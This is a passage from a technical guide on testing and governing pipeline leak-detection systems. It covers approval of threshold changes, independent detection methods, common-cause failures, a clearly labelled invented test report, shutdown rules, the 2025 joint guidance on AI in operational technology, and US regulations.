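Requiring two people to approve a change reduces the danger from a mistake or a single dishonest employee. One should be responsible for detecting leaks and the other for running the control room, because they deal with the consequences of different errors. The system has to enforce the rule, so the tester tries to change a limit in the test copy with one account, then a supervisor's account, then the account the supplier uses for maintenance. If any of these accounts can make the change without a second person's approval, the system is not enforcing the rule.

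Two people can still agree on a bad limit, particularly if both are tired of the same false alarms. They should see the results for the known leaks before they sign. A request to "raise limit from 10 to 15 to reduce nuisance alarms" sounds routine unless it includes a note that a 10 m³/h leak will now lose about 210 m³ before the alarm, instead of 20 m³.

Emergency threshold changes need a faster process. If a failed meter sets off an alarm every hour at night, the shift operator can't wait for an engineer to arrive in the morning. It is reasonable to let one person make a temporary change under the same rules as shelving an alarm, with the change expiring automatically by the end of the shift.

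The log should record each change with its time, the old and new values, the people who approved it, the reason and any expiry date. It should be kept where the people who can change limits cannot edit it. It should also include automatic changes, such as every retraining and every adjustment by software that sets its own limits. The tester can check the log by making one change through each route, such as the operator's screen, the settings file, a software update and a retraining run, and then counting the entries. If an entry is missing, an intruder could use that route to make changes without leaving a record, or an employee could make a change through it and forget to report it.

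A plot of each limit over several years makes slow changes easy to see. For learned detectors, the log also needs to show which data each model was trained on. If a repair crew finds a leak that had been running since March, the engineers can identify every model trained on data from the affected months and retrain it without that data.

### Retuning as the pipeline changes

Refusing all changes to the alarm limit is no safer when the pipeline itself changes. Suppose wear in the meters raises the noise on the example line from 3 to 4 m³/h. If the limit stays at 10 m³/h, false alarms go from one every 97 days to about one a week, and staff may begin to ignore them. Restoring the old rate means raising the limit to about 13.3 m³/h, which increases the smallest leak that the alarm detects within an hour 95% of the time from 15 to 20 m³/h. The company can accept the loss of sensitivity or repair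 the meters.

Learned detectors can become outdated even faster. Kravchik and colleagues cite an earlier study of two sets of recordings made at the same test plant at different times. The plant had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one until it was retrained.

Frequent automatic retuning carries the opposite risk. Suppose the example line's software subtracts the previous week's average imbalance each week to correct for meter drift, and a leak grows by 0.1 m³/h a day. After 200 days the leak has reached 20 m³/h and the line has lost about 48,000 m³. Because each correction subtracts the previous week's leakage along with the drift, the corrected imbalance never averages more than about 1 m³/h. The alarm sounds about five times in that time, compared with two for a healthy line, and staff would probably dismiss all five. Without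 the weekly correction, the alarm would have had about a 90% chance of sounding within the first 30 days, before the leak exceeded 3 m³/h.

A good compromise is to retune the detector after a known change to a pump, meter or product, and to run the original version alongside the new one for several months. If the original raises alarms and the new version doesn't, an engineer checks the pipeline for a cause before accepting that normal operation has changed. The original will raise more false alarms as it ages, so its alarms go to the engineer instead of the control room.

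The company also needs evidence from outside the detector that the line was not leaking when the new training data were recorded. Calibrated meters, tank levels and the monthly reconciliation of volumes can help provide it. They can all miss a very small leak, but such a leak will usually be too small to move the threshold much. Waiting a few months before using new data gives repairs and complaints time to reveal larger leaks. The detector then adapts more slowly, so after a major change to the pipeline, the company may need temporary protection, such as more frequent patrols or manual balances, until it has enough trustworthy data.

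Engineers also have to update the set of known leaks when operating conditions change, because a leak recorded at 1,000 m³/h is weak evidence of how well the system detects leaks on a line that now runs at 1,400. They should add leaks for the new conditions and keep the old ones for as long as the line might return to its previous flow. If detection takes clearly longer under the new limits than under the original ones, a few real withdrawals can confirm the new detection time before anyone relies on it.

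## Choosing detection methods that do not share the same failures

Running a detector's original version alongside a retrained one can expose bad retraining, but both use data from the same meters, so a false outflow reading affects both. To find a leak when the main detector has failed, a company needs a second method that the same fault doesn't affect.

### What two detectors can have in common

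An independent detector shares no sensor, data path, software or settings with the one it checks. Ideally, it also measures a different physical quantity, uses a different clock and is the responsibility of a different person. If anything the two detectors share fails, that one failure can disable both.

| Shared item | Example of a failure that affects both detectors |
|---|---|
| Physical quantity | A leak is too small to stand out from the noise in the flow |
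| Sensor | The outlet meter reads 8 m³/h too high |
| Data path | A radio link fails and the last value stays in place |
| Clock | A wrong time setting pairs readings from different moments |
| Software | An update stops the alarm program on both servers |
| Settings | An engineer copies the same wide limit into both |
| Responsible person | An analyst explains away both alarms with one theory |

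Few pairs of detectors differ in all seven. Engineers can draw each detector's route from sensor to control room and mark every item that appears on both routes. In the test copy, they then stop one component at a time, such as the historian or the time server, and note which detectors stop working. The copy won't include a shared power supply or cable duct, so someone also has to walk round the site to look for these.

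### Two products reading one historian

Suppose the company that runs the example line buys a learned detector from a second supplier. The existing product calculates the volume balance, while the new one uses principal component analysis. Both take their readings from the historian.

If the outflow reading freezes at 1,000 m³/h before a 20 m³/h leak opens, the balance stays at zero, as in the six-hour outage described earlier. The second product calculates a score of

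(1,000 − 1,000)² / 2 = 0

With live readings, the score would have been (1,000 − 980)² / 2 = 200, four times the limit of 50 that corresponds to a difference of 10 m³/h. Two products from two suppliers now indicate an intact pipeline, which will probably make staff more confident even though they have no more evidence than before.

A second product that uses the same data can still be worth buying. It has its own alarm limits, so a bad change to one product leaves the other working, and it may be much more sensitive when the readings are sound. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Pipeline Leak Detection* reports an older withdrawal test in which a new tool using the pipeline's internal readings found the leak in under an hour, while the existing system took fourteen. For a company whose meters are reliable, that improvement may prevent more spillage than a slow independent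 method would, but a second product won't help while the readings are wrong.

### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of leaks. If their misses are independent, both miss the same leak with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose a fifth of each detector's misses come from a cause that disables both. If p is the miss rate and β the share of misses with a shared cause, then

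P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the probability of a joint miss is 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6%. The shared cause accounts for about three-quarters of the joint misses.

A third detector with the same weakness lowers the joint miss rate only to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.1%, whereas one that also misses 10% of leaks but fails independently of the others lowers it to about 0.26%. Improving the two original detectors also helps little if the shared cause remains. Halving their separate misses from 8% to 4% still leaves a joint miss rate of about 2.2%.

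Detectors with no equipment in common can also miss the same leaks, because small leaks are hard for both. Suppose half of all leaks are small and each detector misses 19% of those, but only 1% of the large ones. Each still misses 10% overall, yet together they miss

0.5 × 0.19² + 0.5 × 0.01² = 0.018

or 1.8%. A company should therefore calculate the joint rate separately for each leak size, and look for a second method whose sensitivity does not depend on the flow meters' noise.

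Data sheets don't give β, but engineers can use the test copy to check whether two detectors miss the same leaks. If each detector misses 20 of the same 200 test leaks, chance alone would produce about two joint misses. Six or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such tests, so the engineers should then look for a shared cause. Some of the 200 trials need to include frozen links, false readings and stopped servers, because otherwise the test won't reveal the shared causes that matter most.

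These figures assume that staff act on a single alarm. If they wait for both detectors to agree, and each detector independently misses 10% of leaks, 19% of leaks get no response. Acting on either alarm avoids this, but staff then receive false alarms from both detectors, so both alarm limits must rise slightly to stay within the false-alarm budget.

### Two components without an alarm near New Orleans

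On 27 December 2021, a corroded 16-inch pipeline belonging to Collins Pipeline Company ruptured just east of New Orleans and spilled about 350,000 gallons (1,300 m³) of diesel into a wetland. According to Insurance Journal, Collins told the regulator that two of the three components of its leak-detection system failed to issue alarms. The third component worked as designed and issued an alarm.

The company's report nevertheless stated that the system had not helped identify the spill. Staff had noticed a change in pressure, and flow readings also indicated a problem. The public account did not establish when the third component's alarm sounded or whether the other two components delayed the response.

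If three components each missed 10% of ruptures independently, two or more would miss the same rupture only 2.8% of the time. A large rupture should also be easier to detect than most leaks. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a shared fault, but a single event can't confirm it, and the account does not identify the components or their data sources.

The case is stronger evidence against majority voting. Companies sometimes require two of three detectors to agree, because this removes many false alarms. At Collins, such a rule would have discarded the only alarm. Showing the shift operator a lone alarm along with the state of the other detectors is safer, because the operator can then check whether those detectors had good data.

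Bill Caram of the Pipeline Safety Trust, a campaign group, told the outlet that no US standard set how sensitive or reliable leak detection had to be. *Leak Detection & Computational Pipeline Monitoring (CPM)* (Hernandez, 2025) lists 1 October 2024 as the deadline for older hazardous-liquid lines to have an effective leak-detection system, and notes that CPM is not the only method. A company can therefore comply by using several products that share the same inputs.

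### Who or what notices a leak first

*Performance of European cross-country oil pipelines* (Cech, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) is the newest broad count, covering spills from 1971 to 2024 for Concawe, an oil-industry body. People outside the pipeline company were first to notice 51% of leaks from underground pipelines. Some of them had caused the leak, for example by hitting the pipe with a digger. Automatic systems detected 15% over the whole period and 24% over the last ten years.

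The rolling ten-year share of all spills that the software detected rose to almost 30% by 2016 and then fell to about 20%. Cech and colleagues attribute the fall to smaller leaks, which are harder for the software to detect. This is plausible, but there were only 34 spills in the five years to 2024, including those from theft, so a few cases can noticeably change the percentage.

In the 2024 cases, the size of a leak affected how it was found. Pressure drops led staff to a cracked pipe that lost 487 m³ and to a 4.5 mm hole that thieves had drilled. Local residents found a 10 m³ leak from a repaired joint under a driveway, and a member of the public reported another of about 10 m³ at an illegal tap.

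The US counts are older. The 2012 federal study found that working CPM identified 17 of 86 releases. A 2016 Reuters analysis, reported in the Bangor Daily News, found a similar rate over a longer period, with CPM detecting 19% of the 264 spills since 2010 that occurred while it was working. Of 466 leaks of crude oil and refined products, detection systems of all kinds found 105 and the public found 99. The systems also missed six of the ten largest US spills in that period. Both counts start in 2010 and probably include some of the same spills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be.

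PHMSA's *Pipeline Incident Flagged Files*, which the regulator updates monthly, could provide a newer US count. However, the accident form from PHMSA (2023) requires the company to choose a single "initial indication" from a list that includes CPM, other SCADA information, air patrol, ground patrol and the public. If an alarm sounds while a resident is phoning to report the leak, only one of them is recorded.

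Incident counts leave out leaks that nobody has found. *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways*, which covers 1,976 US gas transmission and gathering incidents from 2010 to 2024, points out that an event enters the data only if it is detected and is large enough to report. A company that installs better sensors may therefore record more leaks than one whose pipes are in worse condition. The paper also found that how an incident was discovered varied with the cause of the failure and was linked to how quickly the company shut the line down.

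### Sensors along the pipe

Many leaks are too small for a balance at any useful speed. In the European records, 42 spills came from holes less than 2 mm across, and they averaged 45 m³. The flow through such a hole is roughly

Q = 0.6 × A × √(2Δp/ρ)

where A is the hole's area, Δp the pressure difference and ρ the density. For a hole 2 mm square, a pressure difference of 40 bar and oil of 850 kg/m³, Q is about 0.8 m³/h. That is a third of the smallest leak that the example line's daily balance can reliably detect, and 45 m³ would take more than two days to escape. Sensors beside the pipe respond to the escaped fluid or its noise, so a leak of 0.8 m³/h is no harder to detect on a line that carries 1,000 m³/h than on one that carries 100.

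**Fibre-optic sensing** uses the glass fibre as the sensor. An instrument at one end sends a laser pulse along the fibre, and every point scatters a little light back. The time the light takes to return gives the location, and changes in the scattered light reveal heat, strain or vibration. FOSA (2023), the fibre-sensing industry's trade association, gives a range of more than 30 miles and a resolution of about 3 feet, though these are sellers' figures. Fine resolution also doesn't mean the system can detect a small leak, because oil at the same temperature as the soil produces little heat signal and a slow drip makes little noise.

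Vibration can trigger an alarm within seconds or minutes, while a temperature change is detectable only once the leaking fluid reaches the cable. Passing lorries and farm machinery may cause false alarms. Field performance also depends on where the fibre lies, so results from one layout may not apply to another. A laboratory test described in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, compared one cable taped along the top of a steel pipe with three types of cable inside it. Companies can often use telecommunications fibre that is already in the ground. If the same cable carries SCADA data, though, a digger that cuts it disables both the sensor and the data link. The fibre instrument should at least report the break immediately.

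**Hydrocarbon-sensing cable** detects oil by contact. In one design, oil soaks into the cable and changes its electrical properties, so an electrical pulse reflects from the wet section and shows where it is. In another, a coating on an optical fibre reacts to the oil. A few litres may be enough if they reach the cable, so in principle it could detect even a leak as slow as the 2 litres an hour estimated at Upper Makefield. The delay depends on the soil and the distance the oil has to travel, and oil that flows away from the cable may never touch it. Old contamination can cause false alarms, and some cables need replacing after contact with oil.

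A related device draws air through a buried tube that lets vapour in. If the air moves at 1 m/s and hydrocarbon reaches the detector 50 minutes after the pump starts, the leak is about 3 km from the detector. If the pump runs once a day, a leak can go unsampled for nearly a day.

**Acoustic sensors** pick up the noise of fluid escaping under pressure. Two sensors on either side of a leak also give its location. If they are L metres apart, the sound travels at a metres per second and it reaches the nearer sensor Δt seconds earlier, then

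distance from the nearer sensor = (L − a × Δt) / 2

With L = 200, a = 1,000 and Δt = 0.06, the leak is 70 m from the nearer sensor. Water utilities use this method widely, although plastic pipes absorb much of the sound. Fixed sensors can respond within minutes, but covering a long pipeline takes many of them. An acoustic tool that travels inside the pipe can find small leaks without permanent sensors, but it detects only leaks that are present when it passes.

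Digging usually accounts for most of the cost of adding a cable to an existing pipeline, so companies tend to reserve cables for places such as river crossings. *Cost Benefit Analysis of Deploying or Retrofitting External-based Leak Detection Sensors* (Bussiere, 2020) aims to give operators a method for weighing the benefits of external sensors against installation, maintenance and operating costs. PRCI, the pipeline industry's research council, published the more recent *Technical Guidance for External Leak Detection Systems on Liquid Hydrocarbon Pipelines* (2026). Any sensor's alarms are independent only if they also bypass the main alarm server. Testers can check the whole chain by creating a harmless signal beside the sensor, such as escaping compressed air for an acoustic sensor, without telling the control room where or when.

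### Aircraft, patrols and telephone calls

Crews on foot or in aircraft look for dead plants, stained soil and oil on water, and sometimes carry infrared cameras or gas sensors. Satellites can cover remote routes, but many cannot image the ground through cloud. None of these methods depends on the pipeline's own readings, but the gaps between visits are long.

Suppose an aircraft flies along the example line every 21 days. A 2 m³/h leak that is visible immediately runs for an average of 10.5 days before the next flight and loses about 500 m³. If the crew has an even chance of noticing it on each flight, the average delay triples to 31.5 days. In September 2016, a flight over a section of the Colonial Pipeline in Alabama that also had no CPM raised no concerns. Two days later, a mine inspector smelled gasoline and found what was then the company's largest gasoline spill in nearly 20 years.

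Public reports cost almost nothing, and people are around at all hours in built-up areas, which helps to explain the European figures. On a remote or underwater line, there may be nobody to notice a leak. A report also has to reach the right people, and the two outside warnings at San Pedro Bay did not.

Testers can therefore phone the number on the pipeline's marker posts at three in the morning, explain that the call is a test, and time how long the message takes to reach the shift operator. They should repeat this through the local emergency service, with its agreement. If the company waits for its own instruments to confirm a report, a fault in those instruments can delay the response to a real leak.

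### Measuring the volume in another way

Where a pipeline runs between two tanks, staff can compare the volume that left one tank with the volume that arrived in the other. This tank reconciliation is independent if staff measure the levels by hand with a tape instead of copying them from SCADA.

If the example line has a tank with a base of 2,000 m² at each end, a tape reading accurate to 3 mm gives a volume accurate to 6 m³. The four readings needed for one day's transfer have a combined error of √4 × 6, or 12 m³. An error of 1 °C in the temperature correction adds about 19 m³ on the day's 24,000 m³ of oil. If these two errors are independent, they combine to about 23 m³. An alarm limit of 68 m³ would then cause a false alarm about once in two years and catch a leak of 4.4 m³/h in a single day 95% of the time.

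The method is slow but requires little besides staff time. A 20 m³/h leak behind a frozen outlet reading would produce a gap of 480 m³ in 24 hours. A tape reading is not truly independent if the person taking it knows the expected answer and rounds towards it, so they should write down the level before seeing the SCADA value.

Water utilities rarely have a tank at each end, so they use night-flow analysis. At its simplest,

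leakage = lowest night inflow − legitimate night use

If a zone of 2,000 homes should use 4 m³/h at 3 a.m. but takes in 9 m³/h, about 5 m³/h is leaking. If leakage there is usually 3 m³/h, a new leak of 2 m³/h has probably opened. Detection takes at least one night, and usually several nights are needed to rule out temporary use, such as someone filling a swimming pool.

Night-flow analysis costs little once the zones have meters, but it often uses the same meter as the zone's learned detector. If that meter reads too low, both methods miss the leak. Reading the meter's register by hand bypasses the telemetry but doesn't correct for a faulty meter. Operators can check for meter error by comparing the metered inflow with the fall in the level of the reservoir that supplies the zone.

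### Switches and wires that bypass the network

A hard-wired pressure switch contains a diaphragm or piston that presses against a spring. When the pressure falls below the set value, the spring moves an electrical contact, which can stop a pump or sound a horn without a network or software. The switch responds within seconds and is cheap compared with a buried cable.

A pressure switch can detect only a large leak. If friction on the example line takes 30 bar at 1,000 m³/h, a 20 m³/h leak halfway along lowers the friction loss by only about 0.6 bar, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary change in flow. But at Bellingham, the pressure fell so far that a switch set at 500 psi would have operated while SCADA was still failing to update. Stopping pumps at another station would have needed a separate communication line. Normal shutdowns also lower the pressure, so the circuit needs a safe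 bypass for them that ends automatically. Engineers must also check that a sudden pump stop will not cause a dangerous pressure surge elsewhere.

A failed switch can go unnoticed for years, as the high-level switch at Buncefield showed. A switch that fails on average once in 20 years will be out of order about 2.5% of the time if technicians test it every year, but about 21% of the time over a decade without testing. The test should change the pressure at the switch and confirm that the horn sounds or the pump circuit opens, since pressing a test button may check only the horn.

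Raw-signal monitoring addresses a different weakness. Many flow meters send their reading as an electric current between 4 milliamps (mA) at zero and 20 mA at full range. A small isolated device measures this current before it reaches the controller. For a meter with a range of 1,250 m³/h,

flow = (current − 4) / 16 × 1,250

At 1,000 m³/h the current is 16.8 mA. If a 20 m³/h leak lowers the outflow to 980 m³/h, the current falls to 16.54 mA. If SCADA still displays 1,000 m³/h, the error arises between the wire and the screen.

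A device accurate to 0.1% of its range would be within about 1.25 m³/h, so it could detect the frozen reading. It could also detect the scaling mistake that turned 1,000 into 1,008, and a replay inside the controller. It can't detect an error in the meter itself, because the false value is already in the current. Each signal needs its own device, and some newer instruments send only digital messages, so it makes sense to start with the inlet and outlet flow meters. The device must not be able to alter the current it measures, and its records need to be stored where a SCADA account can't reach them.

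Comparing the flow meters' raw current signals with the values on the operator's screen does not detect leaks. A separate computer can serve as a second leak detector if it calculates a volume balance from the raw signals at both ends of the pipeline and an estimate of the stored volume, and has its own alarm limit and horn. It still depends on the same flow meters as the first detector.

### Which methods still work in each failure

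In the table, "yes" means the failure does not disable the method. The method can still miss a leak that is too small or too brief.

| Method | Suppressed alert | False sensor data | Stale telemetry | Changed thresholds | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second product on the same historian | Only with its own alarm route | No | No | Yes | It has its own limits but reads the same values |
| Fibre-optic sensing | Only with its own alarm route | Yes | Yes | Yes | It measures heat, strain or vibration beside the pipe |
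| Hydrocarbon-sensing cable | Only with its own alarm route | Yes | Yes | Yes | It reacts to the escaped oil |
| Acoustic sensors | Only with their own alarm route | Yes | Yes | Yes | They pick up the noise of the leak |
| Aerial and satellite surveys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | They do not use SCADA |
| Patrols and public reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | People notice the leak and telephone |
| Tank reconciliation by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Staff measure the levels themselves |
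| Night-flow analysis | If someone reviews it separately | Not if it uses the same meter | Not if it uses the same data link | Yes | It has its own limit but often shares the zone meter |
| Hard-wired pressure switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It has its own sensor, setting and circuit |
| Raw-signal monitor | No | Only errors after the meter | Only values frozen after the meter | No | It compares the wire with the screen |

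The physical consistency checks described earlier would be vulnerable to the same failures as the sensors they use, and a watermark detects stale readings but not leaks.

The federally funded report *Improving Leak Detection System Design, Redundancy and Accuracy* (Shaw, Dutta-Roy and Rose, 2017) strongly recommends using several distinct techniques together. It suggests periodic inspections for extremely small losses, intermittent surveys for small ones, continuous external sensors for critical sections, CPM for medium losses, and pressure and flow monitoring for large ruptures. These methods cover the range of leak sizes well, but they won't necessarily fail independently. CPM and ordinary pressure and flow monitoring usually both depend on SCADA, so a slowed scan could disable the two methods meant for the larger leaks.

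A company on a small budget could begin with a hard-wired switch at each pump station and a daily tank reconciliation by hand. Neither depends on SCADA, and together they would detect a rupture within seconds and most leaks above about 4.4 m³/h within a day. Adding raw-signal monitors to the two flow meters would shorten the time a false or frozen value can go unnoticed. Finding leaks below 4 m³/h would still depend mainly on patrols and the public, so the first stretch of sensing cable should go where a small leak would do the most harm, such as beside drinking-water wells.

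## Deciding whether the system passes and what to do when it cannot be trusted

A company with good independent detectors still has to decide whether its main one is reliable enough to use. It also has to decide in advance what the control room should do when it isn't. US law mostly leaves both decisions to the company.

### What a test report has to contain

A good report lets an engineer who wasn't there repeat the test and get the same result. It identifies the exact software, model file and settings, because the result applies only to that version. It gives the leak sizes, the operating states, the number of trials in each, the time limit for an alarm and the false-alarm budget. It also includes evidence that the company set the limit and the budget before testing. These items overlap with the leak-detection performance measures in Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022), which include sensitivity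 to various leak sizes and robustness under varying operating conditions.

The results should cover normal operation, each of the four failures alone and all six pairs of failures. A system can pass every test of one failure but fail when two occur together, and testing the pairs takes little extra work in a test copy.

The report also has to list any data the testers left out and explain why. On the example line, a leak-free year has 8,766 hours and about four false alarms. A tester who removes four "unusual" hours, or 0.05% of the data, can report a year without a false alarm.

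Finally, the report names the people who chose the test leaks, ran the trials and wrote the verdict. A supplier may have to help set up the copy, but it shouldn't choose the leaks, since large leaks make almost any detector look good. A company's own engineer can run the test if someone else was responsible for buying the system.

### An invented report for the example line

Everything in the next two tables is invented, though the detection times follow from the example line's noise and alarm limits.

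| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Hourly volume balance with a limit of 10 m³/h, in the test copy; fingerprints of the software and settings attached |
| Claim under test | For at least 95% of 20 m³/h leaks, a leak alarm or a warning that leak detection has failed appears on the operator's screen within six hours |
| Operating states | Steady flow at 1,000 m³/h, and start-ups with a limit of 30 m³/h for the first two hours |
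| False-alarm budget | Ten a year, agreed before the test |
| False alarms | Four in 12 months of leak-free readings; at 95% confidence, the true rate is below about nine a year |
| Trials | 59 simulated leaks for each row of results |
| Real withdrawals | Three of 20 m³/h, each of which raised an alarm within an hour |
| Data excluded | 31 hours when technicians had removed the outlet meter for repair |
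| People | An engineer from another department chose the leaks and wrote the verdict; the leak-detection team ran the trials |

| Condition | Alarm or warning within six hours | Average time | Average loss by then (m³) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure, steady flow | 59 of 59 | 1 hour | 20 | Pass |
| No failure, start-up | 59 of 59 | 2.6 hours | 52 | Pass |
| Suppressed alert: the alarm program freezes | 59 of 59 | 3 minutes | 1 | Pass |
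| False data: the outlet meter reads 8 m³/h too high | 59 of 59 | 1.3 hours | 27 | Pass |
| Stale data: the outflow freezes with the status "uncertain" | 59 of 59 | 5 minutes | 2 | Pass |
| Stale data: the outflow freezes with the status "good" | 0 of 59 | – | More than 120 | Fail |
| Changed threshold: the limit is 15 m³/h | 59 of 59 | 1.05 hours | 21 | Pass |
| Outlet meter 8 m³/h too high and limit 15 m³/h | 38 of 59 | 6.3 hours | 126 | Fail |

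The last row shows why it matters to test changes in pairs. A 20 m³/h leak behind the biased meter looks like a 12 m³/h leak, which is above the normal limit but below the raised one. Each change alone delays the alarm by about 20 minutes or less, but together they leave more than a third of the leaks undetected after six hours. A full report would have a row for each of the other five pairs.

The system fails, but the company doesn't have to switch it off. It still finds leaks quickly in most conditions, and the two failed rows show what to repair. The check for identical readings described earlier would catch the frozen outflow, and a second alarm limit at −10 m³/h would usually reveal the biased meter before a leak starts. After making these changes, the engineers should rerun every row and the leak-free year, because each new check can cause false alarms.

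Even a test with no failures would support the claim only for leaks of about 20 m³/h and above. A manager who reads "pass" without the leak size could easily assume that the system also finds leaks of 5 m³/h.

### Signs that the detector is blind

If staff discover that the detector has failed but nothing suggests a leak, they have some time to bring in another check. They don't have that time if a possible sign of a leak appears while the readings are in doubt. At San Pedro Bay and Main Pass, staff kept pumping because they doubted the data. A safer rule is to require a shutdown whenever there is a possible sign of a leak and the readings are in doubt.

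For the first situation, the control room needs a short written list of signs and the checks that take over. The list below would suit the example line.

| Sign | Likely failure | Check that takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The heartbeat stops or a test alarm doesn't arrive | Suppressed alert | A second person watches the detector's own display and calls out any imbalance above 10 m³/h |
| The outlet meter disagrees with the receiving tank, or the imbalance stays negative | False sensor data | Staff measure the tank levels by hand |
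| A flow reading passes its age limit or repeats ten times | Stale telemetry | Staff at both stations phone in the meter totals every hour |
| The live settings differ from the signed copy | Changed threshold | The shift operator compares the imbalance with a printed limit until an engineer restores the settings |
| A resident or an independent detector reports a leak that the main detector has missed | Unknown | None: the shift operator stops the line |

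Some of these checks are much weaker than the detector they replace. Meter totals read out over the phone are nearly as good as the normal balance because they come from the same meters. Tank levels are a poor substitute over short periods. With the tape measurements described earlier, the combined error of the four readings is about 12 m³, so a comparison over one hour would reliably reveal only leaks of about 60 m³/h or more. Over six hours, the threshold would fall to about 11 m³/h.

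The company can work out how long the line may run without a working check from the largest loss it will accept:

longest blind time = acceptable loss / leak size

If a 20 m³/h leak must not lose more than 40 m³, it must be stopped within two hours. Hourly totals reported by phone are frequent enough for this, but tank levels are too slow because a leak of that size takes about three hours to show up in them. If the outlet meter is in doubt and staff have no second meter to read, they should stop the line within two hours, even if there is no sign of a leak.

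The shift operator should be able to declare the detector blind and stop the line without asking anyone. The Code of Federal Regulations requires companies to define a shift operator's authority in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and the role of anyone who can overrule the operator. Companies write these definitions themselves. At Main Pass, the operator said his supervisor had recommended against a shutdown, which is a good reason to state in the definitions that a supervisor may order a shutdown but may not overrule a decision to shut down.

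Returning to normal operation should require two people, at least one of whom was not on shift when the trouble began. Someone who has spent six hours assuming that the radio link was at fault is poorly placed to judge that assumption. The two should see a test alarm arrive, confirm that the readings are current and the settings match the signed copy, and review any readings recovered from the gap in the data.

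Companies can practise all of this during tests they already have to run. The federal rule requires them to test any backup SCADA system and their communication plan for operating the pipeline manually at least once a year. During the same exercise, the tester could freeze the outflow reading on a simulator and time how long staff take to calculate the first balance by hand.

### The cost of stopping for a false alarm

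Stopping at every doubt would prevent some large spills, but most leak alarms are false and shutdowns aren't free. In the simplest comparison, stopping is worthwhile if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L the extra cost of letting a real leak run, and C the cost of a needless shutdown. If C is $50,000 and L is $5 million (both figures invented), the break-even chance is 1%. In the earlier example of a control room with ten pipelines, one alarm in 500 was real before filtering and one in 27 afterwards. Stopping for every alarm would be wasteful in the first case and worthwhile in the second.

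However, this assumes that staff would otherwise ignore every alarm. The filtered list contains about 50 false alarms and 1.9 real ones a year. A rule that requires a shutdown for each would cost up to $2.5 million a year in needless stops. It would pay for itself only if staff would otherwise dismiss more than

2.5 / (1.9 × 5) = 26%

of the real alarms. The true break-even is somewhat lower, because staff would stop for some of the false alarms anyway. The case for a mandatory shutdown therefore depends mostly on how good the company's operators are at recognising leaks, which is why simulator exercises with unmarked leaks are worth the trouble.

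Requiring the example line to stop only when the alarm sounds in two successive hours would avoid many unnecessary shutdowns. Random noise would cause one about once in 600 years. A 20 m³/h leak would trigger the shutdown after about two hours instead of one, and a 10 m³/h leak after about six instead of two. Repeated false alarms from a biased meter would still force a stop, but a meter that bad needs attention anyway. The rule also has to cover restarts, because staff at San Pedro Bay stopped pumping after each alarm but started again without finding the cause.

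Shutdowns can damage the pipeline too. Closing a valve quickly sends a pressure wave back up the line. At Bellingham, an unintended valve closure started the surge that burst the pipe. The pressure rise is ρ × a × Δv, the same formula as for a sudden leak. If the example line has an internal diameter of half a metre, the oil moves at about 1.4 m/s, and stopping it instantly raises the pressure by about 12 bar. US federal regulations (eCFR) limit the pressure during such surges to 110% of the maximum operating pressure. If that maximum is 70 bar, a sudden closure at any valve where the pressure is already above 65 bar would exceed the limit. Stopping the pumps first and closing the valves slowly reduces the surge, but engineers have to calculate its size before they automate a shutdown.

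For a water utility, stopping the supply is often worse than the leak. It can leave fire hydrants dry, and dirty groundwater can enter pipes that have lost pressure. Isolating one zone, or sending a crew to look, usually makes more sense.

Letting a learned detector stop the pumps by itself also lets anyone who can falsify a flow reading stop them. It is reasonable to leave automatic stops to simple devices that respond only to a rupture, such as a hard-wired pressure switch, and to have a person carry out the mandatory stop for a smaller leak. The manual stop takes a few minutes longer, which matters little for a leak of 20 m³/h.

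### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US, Australia, Germany and the UK, published the joint guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. It covers all kinds of industrial AI, but several of its recommendations apply directly to these tests.

CISA and its partners advise companies to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic equipment outside production, possibly with real controllers attached. The system should move into production for further tests only after enough of this work. This sequence resembles the three-stage one for leak detectors, in which staff can falsify readings only in the first stage.

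They also recommend logging the AI system's inputs and outputs with time stamps, and recording its actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. For a leak detector, the inputs are more valuable than the outputs, because the historian may later fill a data gap that was open when the detector made its decision.

Companies should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI system's performance falls below a safe level, and include ways to bypass or replace it in their emergency plans. The guidance gives no numbers for these thresholds. With a budget of ten false alarms a year, the example line could return to the plain volume balance after four in one month. Chance alone would produce that many in only about one month in a hundred. A missed test leak could be another trigger.

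Returning to a non-AI system helps if the model is at fault, but not if the outflow reading is frozen, because the plain balance would use the same reading. The fallback plan therefore has to consider which part has failed. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, and they warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. An operator who has never calculated a balance by hand is unlikely to do it quickly on a night shift.

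The agencies are most doubtful about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, mainly because such models can generate plausible but false information. A language model that summarises an alarm or finds the right page of a procedure doesn't make the safety decision, but one that classifies the alarm as real or false for the shift operator comes very close. A more capable model would make fewer such mistakes but would still depend on the same readings.

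The guidance is voluntary, so an inspector can't cite a company for ignoring it. A company can still write parts of it into a supplier's contract, such as the right to switch off AI features. According to the guidance, current international AI standards mostly suit office computer systems rather than industrial ones.

### What US law requires

Section 195.444 of the federal rules for hazardous-liquid pipelines (Title 49, Part 195) requires an "effective" leak-detection system on most lines that carry liquid without gas. The company must evaluate whether the system can protect people, property and the environment, considering the line's length, size and leak history, the product it carries, how quickly leaks are detected and the distance to response staff. The section sets no smallest detectable leak, detection rate or false-alarm rate. According to Atmos International's *PHMSA FAQs on pipeline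 leak detection*, a supplier's copy of the regulator's answers, inspectors evaluate the company's process for deciding whether its leak detection is adequate. An inspector would therefore have no federal pass mark for judging the invented report above.

Companies that use CPM must also follow API RP 1130, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute, when they operate, maintain and test the system, keep its records and train staff. *49 C.F.R. § 195.134* extends the standard to the design of new systems and replaced components. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety*, the 1998 rule that first adopted the standard, required companies to follow it if they used leak-detection software but did not require them to install such software.

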